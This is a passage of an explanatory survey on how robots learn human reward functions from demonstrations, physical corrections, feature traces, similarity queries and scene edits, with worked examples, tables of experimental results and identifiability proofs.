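In the methods so far, the designer usually fixes the rationality parameter β in advance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot infer it together with the weights:

P(θ, β | ξ_D) ∝ P(ξ_D | θ, β) P(θ, β)

The likelihood comes from the noisily rational model, with every θ fixed at length 1. If the robot has the features the person cares about, some setting of the weights should make the person look fairly reliable. If it lacks one of those features, the person may look erratic under every setting, and the most likely β is close to zero.

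To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a person can guide the arm along five paths. Four of them cover every combination of mug height (low or high) and tilt (level or tilted), so each feature is 0 or 1. The fifth goes around the laptop with the mug at a middle height and slightly tilted, so both features are 0.5. The table gives the probability of two of these paths under whichever weights explain them best.

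| Demonstrated path | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and level | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Round the laptop | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The low, level path makes sense for someone who dislikes height and tilt, and the more reliable that person is, the more likely they are to choose it. But no weights on height and tilt make the path round the laptop the best of the five. The robot can explain that choice only by assuming that the person chose almost at random. A random choice is no evidence about the weights, so the more probability the robot gives to a β near zero, the less it changes its estimate of them.

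Bobu and colleagues suggest that when the most likely β is below a threshold for every setting of the weights, a robot sharing a task with a person could stop and ask for clarification. A robot doing a task on its own could ignore the input and carry on.

### Twelve people guide a cup past a laptop

With demonstrations, the robot can do this calculation after the person has finished, so speed matters little. Bobu and colleagues gave a JACO arm three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's closeness to a laptop. The robot compared 19 settings of the weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. It used a sample of 1,500 computer-generated trajectories to approximate all the paths a person might have chosen. Twelve people guided the arm from a cupboard shelf to a point just above the table.

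| What people tried to do | Robot has the feature? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right weights and high β for 10 of the 12 people | Right weights, with β around 1 |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear weights, low β | No clear weights, β lower still |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some people, "avoid the laptop" with high β; for others, low β | Fairly low β, with "avoid the laptop" somewhat ahead |
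| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Several settings of the weights about equally likely | Right weights, with reasonably high β |

The method worked as intended in the first two scenarios. In the third, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to stay clear of the laptop. Someone protecting the laptop could have chosen the same paths, so the robot was confident in the wrong explanation. When features vary together like this, β can be high even though the robot cannot tell which feature the person cares about.

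In the fourth scenario, the robot comes close to making the opposite error. The table feature adds up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path drops to the table immediately and then skims along it. People instead lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them, but the robot interpreted this as carelessness.

Pooling the demonstrations helped in both cases, but they came from 12 people who moved differently. One person repeating the same path would give the robot much less information.

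### Was there an easier push?

A push needs an answer while the person's hand is still on the arm, and the full calculation is too slow for that. Bobu and colleagues therefore look at effort. They compare the actual push u_H with u*, the lightest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of components in the push, and λ is the weight on effort. The estimate β̂ is high if the person produced the change efficiently and low if a much lighter push would have produced the same change.

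Suppose a push has only two components, sideways and down, only the downward component lowers the mug, and λ = 1. Someone protecting the laptop pushes with 10 units of force sideways and 3 down. A person who only wanted to lower the mug by that much could have pushed down with 3 units and not sideways at all, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × (109 − 9)) = 0.01. Someone who does want to lower the mug, but isn't very precise, pushes with 10 units down and 3 sideways. The smallest push that lowers the mug as far is 10 units down, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × (109 − 100)) = 0.11.

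To find out which values of β̂ count as low, Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to push the arm once while it moved, to change the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from themselves. The researchers then calculated β̂ as if the robot had the relevant feature, and again as if it didn't. The estimates were significantly higher with the feature (p = 0.0017). Without it, they were close to zero, but the pushes still noticeably changed the robot's other features, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

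These recordings let the robot convert β̂ into a number p between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the push was about a feature it has. The update becomes

θ_new = θ + αp(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

If p is 0.1 for the push away from the laptop, the height weight moves to −0.02 instead of −0.2.

Twelve people tested this rule against the ordinary one, which treats every push as meaningful. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot did not represent the feature the person had to correct.

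| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, measured by the features of the arm's motion | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the new rule (p = 0.001) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with the new rule (p = 0.0025) |

The new rule seems to do little harm when the robot has the right features, although 12 people are too few to rule out a small loss. In the survey, participants reported less unwanted learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). They didn't think the robot completed the task or understood them any better, which makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push to correct the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

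The method depends on calibration. One setting describes how much the features vary when a push is about something the robot does not represent. If that setting is far too large or too small, the robot goes back to learning from every push. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to choose it.

### Clumsy or misunderstood?

β̂ can also be low because the person has a weak grip or is moving a heavy arm. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. The careful person from the earlier section, whose arm slides onto the path over the laptop, might look just like someone with a preference that the robot doesn't represent.

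This confusion is only a nuisance if the robot just learns less from the correction. The person then pushes again, perhaps more accurately. It is a bigger problem if the robot asks for lessons about a new feature when it already had the right one.

Comparing several pushes might help distinguish clumsy ones from those about the laptop. Clumsy pushes should miss in different directions, while pushes about the laptop should all point away from it. If a person's hand always slips the same way, moving the laptop could reveal the slip, as with the sliding arm. The estimate β̂ discards the direction of the pushes because it measures only how much effort went unexplained.

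### Teaching the missing feature

Ignoring the push protects the robot's weights but leaves the mug above the laptop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for the robot to learn the missing feature. When the estimated β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for feature traces. To give one, the person puts the robot's hand where the missing feature is strong and guides it to where the feature is weak. For the laptop, a trace starts directly above the keyboard and moves outward until the person is comfortable with the distance. The next trace goes in another direction or starts at another height.

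A small neural network learns a function φ(s) that gives each state s a feature value. It has two layers of 64 units, and for the laptop its input is the positions of the robot's joints and the objects. The network only has to get the order right along each trace, so the person never has to put a number on how close is too close. The probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ takes the same form as a noisily rational choice between two options:

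P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the study, write the training loss as

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − w Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum runs over all pairs of states in the same trace, with s earlier than s′, and trains the network to give later states lower values. If the network gives the earlier state 0.9 and the later one 0.4, the pair adds 0.47 to the loss, compared with 0.97 if the values were swapped.

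The second sum compares the starts of different traces with each other, and the ends with each other. It is smallest when the values in each pair are equal. Without it, the feature's value could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 on one trace and from 0.4 to 0.1 on another, even though both started above the laptop. The number w sets how much this sum counts. If a trace has to start where the feature is at only half its maximum strength, the person can tell the robot.

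A few traces produce a lot of training data. An average trace in the longer study had 31 states, which make 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of starts and ends.

The robot then adds the learned feature to its list with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it couldn't explain. Suppose the push lowered the new feature, closeness to the laptop, by 0.7. This is the largest change, so one-at-a-time learning moves the new weight to 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.35 and leaves the weights on height and tilt unchanged. With this negative weight on closeness, the robot's next plan goes around the laptop.

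### How good are the learned features?

Bobu and colleagues first taught six features to a real JACO arm themselves. They collected 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest, trained networks on samples of these traces, and checked the results at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The hardest feature penalised the arm for being above either of two objects and, more mildly, for passing between them. The network learned the general shape of this feature but missed the details.

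The network could also learn to rely on the wrong input, because an arm's joints all change position together. Training on both positions and orientations worked so badly that the researchers used only one kind of input for each feature. An automatic rule of thumb for choosing between them was right in about 85% of experiments.

The researchers then compared feature traces with learning a reward directly from raw states. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third, which was distance from the table, the laptop or the person. The raw-state method was a maximum entropy learner with a larger neural network, and it also received the two known features. Its demonstrations averaged 61 states, about twice as many as a trace, and the researchers varied the starts and goals to make them informative.

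The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward than the one learned from demonstrations at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations (p < 0.0001). The error fell steadily with more traces but not with more demonstrations. Across 100 pairs of starts and goals, the robot's planned paths also earned more true reward when it had learned from traces (p = 0.0001).

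Feature traces have this advantage partly because they begin in a bad place, so the robot sees bad behaviour as well as good, while demonstrations show mainly good behaviour. From demonstrations, the robot also has to learn what matters and how to trade it off at the same time. But the comparison suited feature traces, because the true reward was a weighted sum of three features, one of which was exactly what the traces taught. Bobu and colleagues also allow that the method that learns from demonstrations might catch up if it had many more of them.

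### Twelve beginners and a mouse

The user study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so 12 people with technical backgrounds taught a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. After practising on one feature, they each gave ten traces per feature for three others: distance from the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person.

The features participants taught were much better than those of an untrained network (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the researchers' own (p = 0.0964). Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found them hard to draw with a mouse. Even before seeing what the robot had learned, the best teachers were more confident than the others that they had succeeded (p = 0.001), so people may be able to judge their own traces to some extent.

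Bobu and colleagues then used the beginners' features to supply the feature the robot was missing in each of the three tasks. The resulting rewards were more accurate than those of the rival method (p < 0.0001), even though that method used experts' demonstrations on a real arm. But experts gave the corrections that set the weights, so no beginner taught the robot a complete reward.

The longer study tested a harder case, in which the robot started with no features. When experts taught two or three features by traces and then gave one demonstration per feature, the robot again learned a better reward than the rival method did from demonstrations alone. With the beginners' features, it had no reliable advantage. Errors in several features probably add up, and the mouse may have made them worse. The evidence therefore supports using feature traces to add one missing feature to a mostly complete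 list, but does not yet support having a beginner build the whole list.

### Knowing what is missing and acting it out

A feature trace requires the person to know which feature the robot lacks. Bobu and colleagues think this is a fair assumption, because the person has just pushed the arm for a reason. But they told their participants which features to teach and showed them a picture of the practice feature. Someone at home may feel that the arm is moving badly but not know whether the problem is its speed, its closeness or its approach from behind.

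The person must also be able to demonstrate the feature. Distance from a laptop is easy to show because every movement away from the laptop demonstrates it. Slowing down near objects is harder to show well. Bobu and colleagues say that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to show, and they expect people to find hard limits cumbersome because the value jumps instead of falling gradually. One remedy they propose is for the robot to choose starting positions where several networks trained on the same traces give different outputs. The person would no longer have to think of informative traces but would still need to know what to show.

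A trace can also be hard to demonstrate safely because it begins in the worst position. The person has to hold the mug over the laptop to teach the robot not to go there. Using an empty mug removes the risk in this case, but a trace about sharp objects near a face would be harder to stage. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses a virtual robot in extended reality for this reason, since it can't damage anything.

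### Asking which motions are alike

In *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the robot shows a person three motions and asks which two are most similar, so the person doesn't have to name a feature or guide the arm. Someone who cares about height and distance from the laptop will pair two paths that both stay low and keep away from it, even if the paths otherwise look quite different.

A network turns each motion into a short list of numbers. If the person pairs motions A and B and leaves out C, the training loss is

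max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0) + max(d(A, B) − d(B, C) + m, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two lists and m is a margin. Training pulls A and B together and pushes C away, until C is further from each of them than they are from each other by at least m. The robot can then learn a particular person's reward from comparisons, using these lists as its features.

The method needs many answers. In a simulated arm with four relevant features, 100 answers were too few to help, but with 1,000 the method did better than all the others tested. Ten people then answered 100 questions each about motions that differed in height and closeness to a laptop. A network trained on their pooled answers predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained one. It also made predictions of each person's preferences more accurate (p = 0.025), even when the researchers left that person's answers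 out of training (p = 0.043).

These gains were much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when one pair matched in height and another in distance from the laptop, and some changed their judgement with the viewing angle. Still, a manufacturer could collect such answers from many people before selling a robot. Feature traces are better suited to filling gaps found later, when one household cares about something that few others do.

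### What newer work keeps and replaces

Ngui and colleagues keep the idea of a feature trace but show that moving the arm is sometimes not enough. They put a cup next to a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. Every trace away from the laptop also led away from the cup, and neither the original network nor any of three newer ones learned that only the laptop mattered. Ngui and colleagues therefore also let people make traces by moving the objects while the robot's motion stays the same.

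The researchers also taught a feature for avoiding the laptop that applied only when the robot was carrying an open cup. The original network has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned to avoid the laptop with a closed cup too. Two of the newer networks received that information, along with traces marked "no preference" for the closed cup, and came close to zero error when the cup was closed. The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet tested the method with users.

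Other work relies more on language. A spoken correction can add a missing feature without any traces, which helps a person who can name the problem but not demonstrate it. Bobu, who now leads a laboratory at MIT, lists three reward-learning papers at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. One is about learning rewards online from language and physical corrections, one is about scaling reward models across tasks and kinds of robot, and one is about recovering when a reward model is misaligned.

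Larger reward models should have fewer gaps, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. As Bobu and colleagues point out, a flexible enough model can fit some reward to almost any individual push, so the person never looks erratic and β stays high. The robot would then need many varied corrections to discover that no single reward explains them all.

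## Moving the objects and changing the room

Suppose a cup always stands right beside the laptop, so a path that passes close to one passes equally close to the other. The robot has a feature for closeness to each. If x is a path's closeness to the pair, these features contribute

θ_L x + θ_C x = (θ_L + θ_C) x

to the reward, where θ_L is the weight on laptop closeness and θ_C is the weight on cup closeness. Only the sum of the weights matters. Someone who protects the laptop, with weights (−4, 0), gives every path the same probability as someone who protects the cup, with weights (0, −4), or someone who minds both equally, with weights (−2, −2). After a thousand demonstrations, the robot's probabilities for the three explanations would be exactly where they started.

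Now somebody moves the cup to the right side of the table and leaves the laptop on the left. The arm can pass on either side, and the two routes are equally long. The left route has a laptop closeness of 1.0 and a cup closeness of 0.2, and the right route has the reverse. With β = 1 and equal priors, one demonstration of the right route has this effect:

| Explanation | Weights | Probability of the right route | Belief after seeing it |
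|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | (−4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Avoid the cup | (0, −4) | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Avoid both | (−2, −2) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Moving the cup far from the laptop makes it easier to tell which object a person is protecting. If the cup moves only a few centimetres, the closeness values on each route might be 0.60 and 0.55. A person protecting the laptop then takes the right route 55% of the time, compared with 45% for a person protecting the cup. The robot would need about 150 such demonstrations to separate the two explanations as well, on average, as one demonstration does when the objects are far apart.

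### What a single room leaves open

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider two environments, M₁ and M₂, with the same features and the same true weights θ*. For any two trajectories that are possible in an environment, ΔΦ is the difference between their feature totals. Let V₁ be the span of these differences in M₁, meaning every vector that we can build by scaling them and adding them together, and let V₂ be the same for M₂. Finally, let W(M) be the set of weights that agree with every answer an error-free person could give in environment M. The theorem is:

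If V₁ ⊊ span(V₁ ∪ V₂), then some θ ≠ θ* is in W(M₁) but not in W(M₁) ∩ W(M₂).

In words, if the second environment contains a feature difference that we can't build from those in the first, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but conflict with feedback from the second. The proof constructs such weights:

1. Take a feature difference z that is in V₂ but not in V₁. Subtract the part of z that lies in V₁. The remainder, u, is perpendicular to every feature difference in M₁.
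2. Add a multiple of u to the true weights. Since u · ΔΦ = 0 throughout M₁, the weights θ* + εu rank all trajectories there exactly as θ* does.
3. In M₂, find a difference ΔΦ′ between a trajectory that the person likes at least as much and one that they like no better, with u · ΔΦ′ ≠ 0. Flip the sign of u if necessary to make this product negative.
4. Choose ε larger than θ* · ΔΦ′ / |u · ΔΦ′|. The new weights then rank those two trajectories the wrong way round.

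When the cup stands beside the laptop, V₁ contains only multiples of (1, 1), so u can be (1, −1). In the second scene, the right route minus the left route is ΔΦ′ = (−0.8, 0.8). A person protecting the laptop prefers the right route by 3.2, and u · ΔΦ′ is −1.6, so adding εu to that person's weights reverses the preference for any ε above 2. With ε = 4, the wrong weights are (0, −4), which are those of someone protecting the cup.

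The theorem guarantees that the wrong weights misrank some pair of trajectories in the second environment. The robot may still behave well there, because it might never take either trajectory. Some ambiguity can also remain when V₁ already contains every direction.

That happens because an error-free answer shows only which trajectory scores higher, which gives the constraint θ · ΔΦ ≥ 0. With two weights, the constraint's boundary is a straight line through the origin, and the true weights lie on one side of it. With more weights, the boundary is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each side is called a half-space. The robot can keep only the weights on the correct side of every boundary. These form the intersection of the half-spaces, which is a wedge in the two-weight case. Larian and colleagues limit the length of θ to 1 and use the size of the wedge as their measure of ambiguity.

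In the first cup scene, going round the pair instead of over it shows that θ_L + θ_C ≤ 0, which leaves half of the disc of possible weights. Repeating the demonstration adds the same constraint, so it doesn't narrow the weights further. In the second scene, the right route shows that θ_C ≥ θ_L, which leaves a quarter of the disc. If a third scene makes the person choose between a cup closeness of 1.0 and a laptop closeness of 0.5, and they go past the cup, about 20% remains. Each new trade-off can narrow this wedge, but a finite number of exact answers will usually still leave a range of possible weights.

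Larian and colleagues also compare two small grids. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the first grid also fits the best behaviour in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first. A person who teaches in the first grid can therefore skip the second. They then computed the wedge for 200 random six-cell layouts, and its size varied greatly even though every layout had the same two features.

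### Five pieces of feedback or an unlimited number

The kind of feedback determines which of a room's constraints the robot receives. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Larian and colleagues tested four kinds of feedback on one small grid. They drew between one and 20 pieces of feedback of each kind at random, repeated the draw 100 times and measured the average wedge. They also calculated the wedge that unlimited feedback would leave.

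| Feedback | What one piece compares | Rank with five pieces | Rank with unlimited feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The action shown in each state with every other action there | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison | Any two trajectories | 2 | 1 |
| Correction | The robot's trajectory with a better one from the same start | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency stop | A trajectory with the same trajectory halted partway | 4 | 4 |

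Rank 1 means the smallest wedge. A single demonstration left only a thin wedge, and further demonstrations narrowed it little because they can show the best path from each start but not which of two poor paths is worse. Comparisons can also rank poor paths and paths with different starts, so they keep adding constraints. After 15 to 20 pieces of feedback, comparisons had narrowed the wedge nearly as much as demonstrations had.

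Corrections and stops levelled off while their wedges were still much larger. A correction can't compare trajectories with different starts. A stop is even more limited, because a trajectory and its halted version differ only in the features of places that the trajectory visits.

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons beat each of the other three kinds, provided that at least one ranking doesn't already follow from the other feedback. The order among the other three comes from the grid, so it might differ elsewhere. In the experiment, a demonstration and a comparison each count as one piece of feedback, although guiding a seven-jointed arm takes far more effort than choosing between two motions. Even unlimited comparisons can't separate preferences about the cup from preferences about the laptop while the two stand together.

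### A teacher who knows the reward

Larian and colleagues use these constraints to choose where to teach. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), has three steps:

1. List every distinct constraint that any available feedback could produce in any of the training environments.
2. Pick the environment that offers the most constraints, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until the chosen environments cover the whole list.
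3. Within those environments, pick individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

They tested it on two kinds of simulated world, a 6-by-6 grid and LavaMiniGrid. LavaMiniGrid had four features: distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava, and a small penalty per step. For each kind, they generated 50 environments with different layouts and the same true weights, and kept ten out of the teaching. The comparison method drew the same number of pieces of feedback at random across the environments. In both cases, the learner inferred its weights with Abbeel and Ng's maximum margin method. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times.

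On the held-out grids, HSCOT left no regret with any kind of feedback, and on the held-out lava worlds it left almost none. Random teaching left more regret in every case. HSCOT also used fewer environments, though the differences were mostly small:

| Feedback | Grid: HSCOT | Grid: random | Lava: HSCOT | Lava: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
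| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

With corrections in the lava worlds, for example, both methods used about seven environments, so HSCOT's advantage must come mostly from which environments and feedback it picked. The lava worlds also show that the ranking of feedback types depends on the task. With random teaching there, emergency stops worked better than comparisons because the stops tended to happen just before the robot entered lava, the feature with by far the largest weight. Comparisons were less useful because two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

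The teacher in this method knows the true weights, uses them to work out every constraint in advance, and never makes a mistake. A person at home knows roughly what they want, but couldn't express it as numerical weights or calculate which arrangement of the table would rule out the most alternatives. The experiment therefore measures how much well-chosen lessons could achieve, but not how a person or a robot would find them.

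### When do a few environments determine the reward?

In earlier work, Amin and Singh asked how many environments an observer needs if it doesn't know the reward. They first imagine an experimenter who can build any environment from a fixed set of states. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in a state or switch to its partner. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is better, so a knockout tournament finds the best state, and a second one finds the worst. In every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. The experimenter repeatedly halves the range of possible values for α to find the one at which the agent is indifferent, and this value gives the state's reward.

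The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error on a scale from the worst reward to the best. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 environments. But the agent has to be perfectly rational, its reward must depend only on the state, and the experimenter has to see what it would do in every state. The procedure also needs environments that a kitchen can't provide, such as one where a robot arm has a 30% chance of jumping to the worst state, and Amin and Singh themselves call this much control over the environment unrealistic.

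Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough if the person is noisily rational. They start with what one environment leaves open. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

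produces exactly the observed behaviour, where E[v(s′)] is the average value of v in the next state. The observer can choose v freely, so an environment with n states leaves n numbers undetermined. These are the bonuses and charges of potential shaping, stored as an average for each action.

In a second environment, the same actions lead to different states, so the averages change. A reward that explains both records must fit the formula in each environment, with a separate v for each. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that the formula allows in both. Two such environments determine the reward up to that constant. The person's discount rate can differ instead of the environment, so watching someone do the same task in a hurry may help.

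Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how to calculate whether two particular rooms meet this definition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the transition probabilities of both environments in one matrix and prove that the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. They also give a similar test for rewards that are weighted sums of features, which is easier to pass when there are few features.

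| | Amin and Singh | Cao and colleagues, Rolland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Always acts optimally | Is noisily rational, with a known β |
| The observer's data | The best action in every state | The exact probability of every action in every state |
| Environments | Any that the experimenter wants, about log(d/ε) of them | Two that differ in the right way |
| What the observer learns | The reward up to scale and a constant, within ε | The reward up to a constant |

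The second approach needs fewer environments because exact probabilities contain much more information than best actions. But a robot that has seen only a few demonstrations can only roughly estimate those probabilities. Cao and colleagues note that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward, much as with the cup that moved only a few centimetres.

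Some parts of a person's reward stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that changes independently of the person's actions and everything else in the environment. If the lights in a room run on a timer, for example, nothing the person does with the mug reveals whether they like the lights on, which matters only once the robot can control the lights.

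### A robot that doesn't know the reward

A robot can also choose among the available arrangements. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that considers the least informative possible outcome in each environment and picks the environment where that outcome would rule out the most reward functions. They tested it on the mazes from their single-environment experiment, where one maze left an error of more than 5 on a scale of 10. After 25 mazes chosen by the greedy rule, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27. The best result with randomly generated mazes was 0.97, which the greedy rule had matched after 16 mazes.

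In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) have the robot find the plan with the lowest expected regret in each candidate environment, given its current beliefs, and choose the environment where that regret is highest. If the robot considers the three explanations in the cup example equally likely, its expected regret is zero while the objects stand together, because the same route is best under all three. When the objects are apart, whichever side the robot picks loses 3.2 under one of the explanations, so its expected regret is about 1.07. It would therefore ask for the cup to be moved. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that moving an object or adding an obstacle usually takes little effort.

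The newest method, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), estimates how strongly the person's behaviour in each environment depends on each combination of weights. The robot first goes through every available environment to estimate the weights roughly. It then asks for demonstrations wherever behaviour depends most on the combinations it knows least about. Villin and colleagues prove that after this first phase, the worst regret in any available environment falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, combinations that none of the available environments reveal can cause additional error. More demonstrations can't reduce that error, which is consistent with Larian and colleagues' theorem.

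They tested the method with simulated experts. The robot could choose among ten randomly generated environments and received 100 demonstrations. The table gives its worst regret, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 environments it had never seen. In one version of the test, the ten environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were nearly alike and others very different.

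| Where the robot saw demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Where it expected to do worst | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn, then the most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| The most informative from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

In the evenly varied set, most of the improvement came from using several environments, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered more when many of the environments were redundant. This suggests that for someone teaching a robot at home, arranging the table in a few very different ways may be enough, without calculating which arrangements are best.

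The first phase, which the proof requires, slowed learning in practice. With 100 random mazes to choose from, the robot that skipped this phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a robot that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The robot that kept it caught up only after about 60. Villin and colleagues' rule often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. Their simulated expert then wandered at random, which revealed that all the cells it could reach were equally good. A real person who couldn't reach the goal would probably stop, so this may not work outside a simulation. The rule by Kleine Buening and colleagues tends to avoid such mazes, because a robot can lose little reward in a maze where no one can reach a goal.

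Often nobody chooses how the room is arranged, and the robot has to work with what it finds. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a robot that receives one task after another and gets a demonstration only when its plan is worse than the best one by more than ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the weights it still considers possible, and it plans with the weights at the centre. Each demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the robot draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. With three weights, the new ellipsoid has at least 12% less volume.

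The total number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of weights, whatever order the tasks come in. If the room never changes, the robot makes few mistakes but also learns little about the weights. When someone moves the cup, the robot may make a mistake and learn from it. The guarantee assumes that the person notices every serious mistake and then demonstrates the best behaviour perfectly. The correction also comes only after the mistake, which is acceptable if the robot takes a slightly long route but not if it spills coffee on a keyboard.

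### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

In the methods described so far, the person has to demonstrate the task again after each rearrangement. Ngui and colleagues instead use the rearrangement itself as feedback. Their method, FERRET, replays the same robot motion while the person edits the scene until that motion is acceptable. For example, if the arm passes over a laptop, the person moves the laptop and leaves the arm's path unchanged. In the researchers' extended-reality system, the person can also change an object's properties, such as by replacing an empty cup with a full one.

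When a person drags the arm away from a laptop, the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from the table edge may all change too. The person could have cared about any of these. An edit to the scene leaves the motion as it was, so it rules out all explanations based on the motion alone. In the cup example, moving the arm changes both closeness values together, but moving the laptop changes only one of them, which is a feature difference the original scene couldn't provide.

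To learn from edits, the robot needs inputs that change when an object moves. Ngui and colleagues' relational model describes each object by the hand's position relative to it, together with the object's type and properties, such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. Sliding the laptop 20 cm to the left therefore has the same effect on the laptop's inputs as moving the hand 20 cm to the right. A small network g turns the description r_o of each object o into a score, and the model combines the scores into one feature value:

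φ = softplus(τ log Σ exp(g(r_o)/τ))

The sum runs over all the objects, and the softplus function keeps the result positive. The model then rescales φ to lie between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, as in the experiments, the object with the highest score dominates. If the laptop scores 2 and the cup −1, the expression inside the softplus is 2.001, so the cup adds almost nothing.

Two other models, Graph and SoftGraph, represent the scene as a set of linked points and learn the relations between those points during training. The links also connect the objects to each other, so these models can represent an open cup next to a laptop, for example. Ngui and colleagues compared all three models with the original network for feature traces.

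| What the robot should learn | Traces made by moving the arm | Traces made by moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | All four models learned it, though Graph needed more traces | Relational succeeded; Graph and SoftGraph avoided too wide an area; the original network found only small areas above the laptop |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | All four models failed | Relational came close; Graph and SoftGraph again avoided too wide an area; the original network failed |
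| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | Graph and SoftGraph had almost no error with a closed cup; the original network treated both cups alike | Not tested |

The second scenario is the best evidence for editing the scene, but it also shows that the edits need a suitable model. The relational model did best with them because its designers had built in the assumption that distance from each object matters. The graph models had to learn this from the data, but they handled the closed cup better.

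Some ambiguity remains even when the motion is held fixed. Sliding the laptop away from the arm may also move it further from the cup or nearer to the edge of the table, and the person might care about either. In a real home, people also move laptops to use them, so a robot that treated every rearrangement as a correction would learn preferences they don't have.

An edit also teaches the robot what matters, but not how much. Ngui and colleagues suggest that a person could stop editing at the exact point where the motion becomes acceptable, which would show how much the preference matters compared with the effort of moving. They haven't tested this yet. So far they have made all the traces themselves, but they plan a user study to find out when people prefer to correct the scene rather than the robot.

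## Adding words to a demonstration or a push

The person in the mug scene can also tell the robot to stay away from the laptop. A sentence can name what the person cares about, while a demonstration shows how to act, so each can fill gaps the other leaves. "Stay away from the laptop" doesn't specify which side the arm should pass on or how much distance is enough, and people often shorten it to "stay away". Several recent methods use a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text, to connect what a person says to the quantities the robot measures.

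### Marking which numbers matter

Hwang and colleagues call their method Masked IRL. Their robot describes each instant with 19 numbers: three for the position of its hand, nine for the hand's orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A neural network turns these numbers and the instruction into a reward, so one network can serve many preferences.

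A network this flexible can fit a few demonstrations by relying on numbers that have nothing to do with what the person wants. Masked IRL discourages this in three steps:

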